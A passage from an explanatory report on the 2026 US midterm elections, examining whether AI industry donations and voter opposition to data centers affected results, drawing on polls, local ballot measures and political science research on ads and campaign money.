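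The industry's help, $4.8 million by Stan's account, may also have hurt Graham, because Andrews made an issue of it. The ads may have won some voters while the publicity about them lost others. Graham's defeat doesn't show which effect was larger, because he might have lost by more without the ads.

### What voters told pollsters

In the NBC and CBS exit polls, 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, as did about three-quarters in an Associated Press survey. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby, but they still voted mainly for Republicans.

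That last finding matters because a position can be popular without changing anyone's vote. CBS found that 62 percent of Republicans, 78 percent of independents and 87 percent of Democrats opposed a local data center. Those Democrats would have voted for Democrats anyway, and an issue can decide an election only by getting people to switch sides or to vote when they would have stayed home.

Pollsters got very different answers when they asked how important the issue was.

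| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Were AI and data centers a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centers? | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, direct question | How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, two-step question | Did they influence your vote at all? If so, how much? | 33% influenced |
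| TrueDot | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers |

TrueDot's poll is the most useful, although OpenAI paid for it and had an interest in a low number. The firm divided its sample of 1,952 registered voters at random, so the 24-point difference between the first two TrueDot results must come from the wording or from chance. People asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little, but when the pollster first offers "it didn't matter" as an answer, many choose it. The NBC question resembled TrueDot's direct one, which suggests that 56 percent is too high.

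Lundry, who compared these surveys, concluded that the midterms were about affordability and that data centers were "the part of it voters could see." In NBC's exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above data centers.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues the opposite. Its columnist, Christian Britschgi, supports data centers and thought voters hostile to them had punished Trump, nearly the only national politician still praising them. Britschgi argued that 3 percent is a lot for an issue hardly anyone would have named in 2024, and that anger about data centers was adding to a broader anger about prices.

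Britschgi also reported evidence against this view. Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, and operatives in both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Britschgi suggested that the issue did little to set Democrats apart because Republicans had turned against data centers too. The pattern could also reflect which candidates ran the ads. Candidates in hard races buy more attack ads, and they would do worse than candidates in easy races even if every ad helped.

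Several Republicans who had taken a harder line on data centers still lost, including Bresnahan, Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan and Texas Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to go further than he did. Either voters did not believe these Republicans had changed their positions, or they were voting on other issues.

Hashim judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. That is the most defensible reading of the evidence from Ohio, South Carolina and the surveys.

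### The local ballot measures

Voters decided directly on data centers in 47 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Lundry, who built a tracker for the measures, found that the side favoring restrictions won 46, with a median vote share of about 77 percent. Earlier reports gave smaller totals, such as 40 of 41, probably because they counted fewer measures.

The city council in Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed in the summer, but residents still overturned all four rezonings with about 80 percent of the vote. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected an agreement for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin.

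Opposition to data centers was greater when the proposal was more concrete. Restrictions on a specific project won an average of 79 percent of the vote, while procedural rules that did not mention data centers averaged 51 percent. The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected one of these procedural rules, which would have required an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects.

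These votes are the clearest proof that opposition to data centers affects how people vote, but they are a poor guide to who wins a Senate race. About 260,000 people voted on the measures, many of them in places where residents had organized over an existing dispute. The measures also had no party labels, so a Republican in Ashville could reject the data centers and then vote for Husted.

### What campaign ads do to votes

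Political scientists have usually found that campaigns persuade very few people in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a group contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters the group didn't contact. The best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero.

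Kalla and Broockman found some exceptions. Contact months before an election could change opinions, but the effect faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and they invested heavily in identifying the voters who would be persuaded by it. Husted's record on data centers was unusually unpopular, but a statewide television ad reaches everyone watching, not just those voters.

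The effects in the experiments were larger in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't just choose by party. By that logic, the AI groups' money was more likely to make a difference in Bores's primary than in Graham's general election.

Few of the 49 experiments involved television, on which Senate campaigns spend heavily. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied results from 2000 to 2018. They compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a television market's boundary, where otherwise similar voters see different numbers of ads, and followed counties over time. Ads did move votes, mainly by persuading people rather than raising turnout. The effects were much larger in races below the presidential level, where voters know less about the candidates.

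In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti used market boundaries to study presidential elections. They found that increasing one party's advertising advantage by one standard deviation, a sizable but not extreme change, improved its margin by about half a percentage point. A Senate campaign could expect a larger gain from the same advantage, but if both sides buy thousands of ads, the effects largely cancel out.

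The effects of television ads also wear off. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign to let them randomize when and where its first ads ran. Perry's support rose where the ads appeared, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. An ad Brown ran in July would have had to be repeated many times to matter in November.

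Later research is more encouraging for campaigns. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) found that during the 2020 presidential race, information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Trump, about whom voters already knew a great deal. Attacks on a newcomer such as Graham may therefore have had more potential to persuade voters than attacks on Husted, who had held statewide office in Ohio for years.

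*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Luke Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 ads that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Some ads worked noticeably better than others, but common theories about persuasion poorly predicted which ones. Testing can therefore make a campaign's spending more effective, and rich campaigns gain most because they can show the best ad to the most people. But the tests measured opinions soon after people saw an ad, so they don't show how much of the effect lasts until election day.

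Given this research, the gifts to the two Republican Senate groups are very unlikely to have changed a result. Republicans spent more than $200 million on advertising in Ohio alone, according to *Democrats flip Ohio Senate seat with Sherrod Brown comeback win* (Lotz, 2026). If Senate Leadership Fund and the NRSC had spent all $2.8 million from tracked AI donors there, the money would have paid for about 1.4 percent of the Republican ads. The Republican candidate lost by about five points.

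The $42 million that such donors gave MAGA Inc. could have bought far more, but it equaled only about a fifth of Republican ad spending in that one state. Crypto donors spent more against Brown than AI donors did. White put the cost of the crypto donors' Ohio campaign at $64 million.

### What donations do in Congress

Donors may care more about access than about who wins. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donating brings access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose whether the request described them as local donors or only as local constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often to people described as donors.

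Because the wording was assigned at random, the difference must come from the donations and not from some other quality of the visitors. But the experiment involved only one group, and it measured meetings, not what lawmakers did afterward. It also didn't measure how much more access a donor gets for $12.5 million than for $1,000.

Evidence on legislators' votes is more mixed. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), reviewed about 40 studies of whether PAC donations affect roll-call votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. In their own analysis, party, constituents and personal views almost entirely explained how legislators voted.

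The paper's title refers to a second argument, that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought policy. Their donations are tiny compared with the trillions of dollars at stake in government decisions. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most giving, especially by individuals, is a way of taking part in politics, like volunteering.

Thomas Stratmann (2005) disagreed in *Some Talk*. A study that finds no significant effect may be too small to detect one. When Stratmann pooled the results from the same literature, he could reject the hypothesis that money has no effect. Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Campaign Contributions' Impact on Roll Call Voting*, estimated that donations affected about one-third of votes, after allowing for donors' tendency to support politicians who already agree with them.

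Donations may also have effects that roll calls don't show, because a bill's authors have settled most of the details that a company cares about by the time it reaches the floor. Amy McKay's *Buying Amendments?* (2020) compared lobbyists' written requests on the Affordable Care Act with amendments that senators offered in committee. Senators were more likely to propose what a lobbyist had asked for if that lobbyist had given them money or raised it for them. The study was not an experiment, so the donations may partly reflect existing relationships.

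In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies benefit financially from their campaign contributions. They compared the share prices of companies whose favored candidates had barely won with those of companies whose candidates had barely lost, and found no gain from backing the winner. Their method would miss favors that a company could get from either candidate, which may be what companies that give to both parties are buying.

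The failure of the moratorium on state AI laws is evidence against the idea that donations simply buy votes. The Senate passed the tax deduction for servers the same day, with much less public argument. Research on donors' access to lawmakers suggests that donors have the best chance of influencing provisions like the deduction, which few voters notice, but it doesn't show that donations produced the deduction.

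Donors will probably adjust to the new majority. Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer's *Money in Exile* (2016) studied members who lost committee seats because their party had lost many seats in Congress. Businesses that those committees oversaw cut their donations to the departing members and gave more to their replacements from the other party. If the pattern holds, technology company PACs will give more to Democrats in 2027, whatever Democrats said about data centers in 2026.

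### Since the vote

Democrats first promised investigations. On election night, Robert Garcia of California, in line to lead the House Oversight Committee, issued the statement "Lawyer up." Ron Wyden, who has proposed a new tax on data centers, responded to the results with one word, "Subpoenas." Morrison Foerster expects data centers and AI to be prominent in several committees' investigations. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to review their past dealings with the government and their rules for keeping documents before the new Congress meets on January 3.

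The same law firm warned companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. That advice could apply to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A congressional committee could now demand records showing whether companies were paying for their own power as promised.

In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) began a list of investigations that lawmakers said they would pursue, with separate categories for data centers and for ties between the White House and the industry. On November 23 Hakeem Jeffries, whom Democrats had chosen as the next Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" investigation of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

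Jeffries's statement is early evidence that industry donations to HMP have not made House Democratic leaders friendly to every company in it. The evidence is weak because Nvidia competes with AMD, whose chief executive donated to HMP, and because the statement did not address where companies may build data centers or who pays for their power.

Democrats will find it harder to pass laws than to hold hearings. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 54 Democrats would need six Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats, in which case they would need only four Republicans. He predicted an AI safety law in the first months of 2027 and said that even data center moratoriums "may" be possible. His prediction of a safety law is plausible, since members of both parties have less reason to fear the industry's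 super PACs than they did in October. A national moratorium would be much harder to get past Trump.

States can act without Congress or the president. The incoming Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoriums on new data center construction, according to *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned increase in US data center capacity, Hashim reported. That figure is a forecast of capacity that might be delayed, and these governors may settle for conditions on new projects, as other politicians have.

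The donors' side has conceded little. Leading the Future said it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares." Sam Altman, however, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Elon Musk, who had given Senate Leadership Fund $10 million, wrote after the results that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now."
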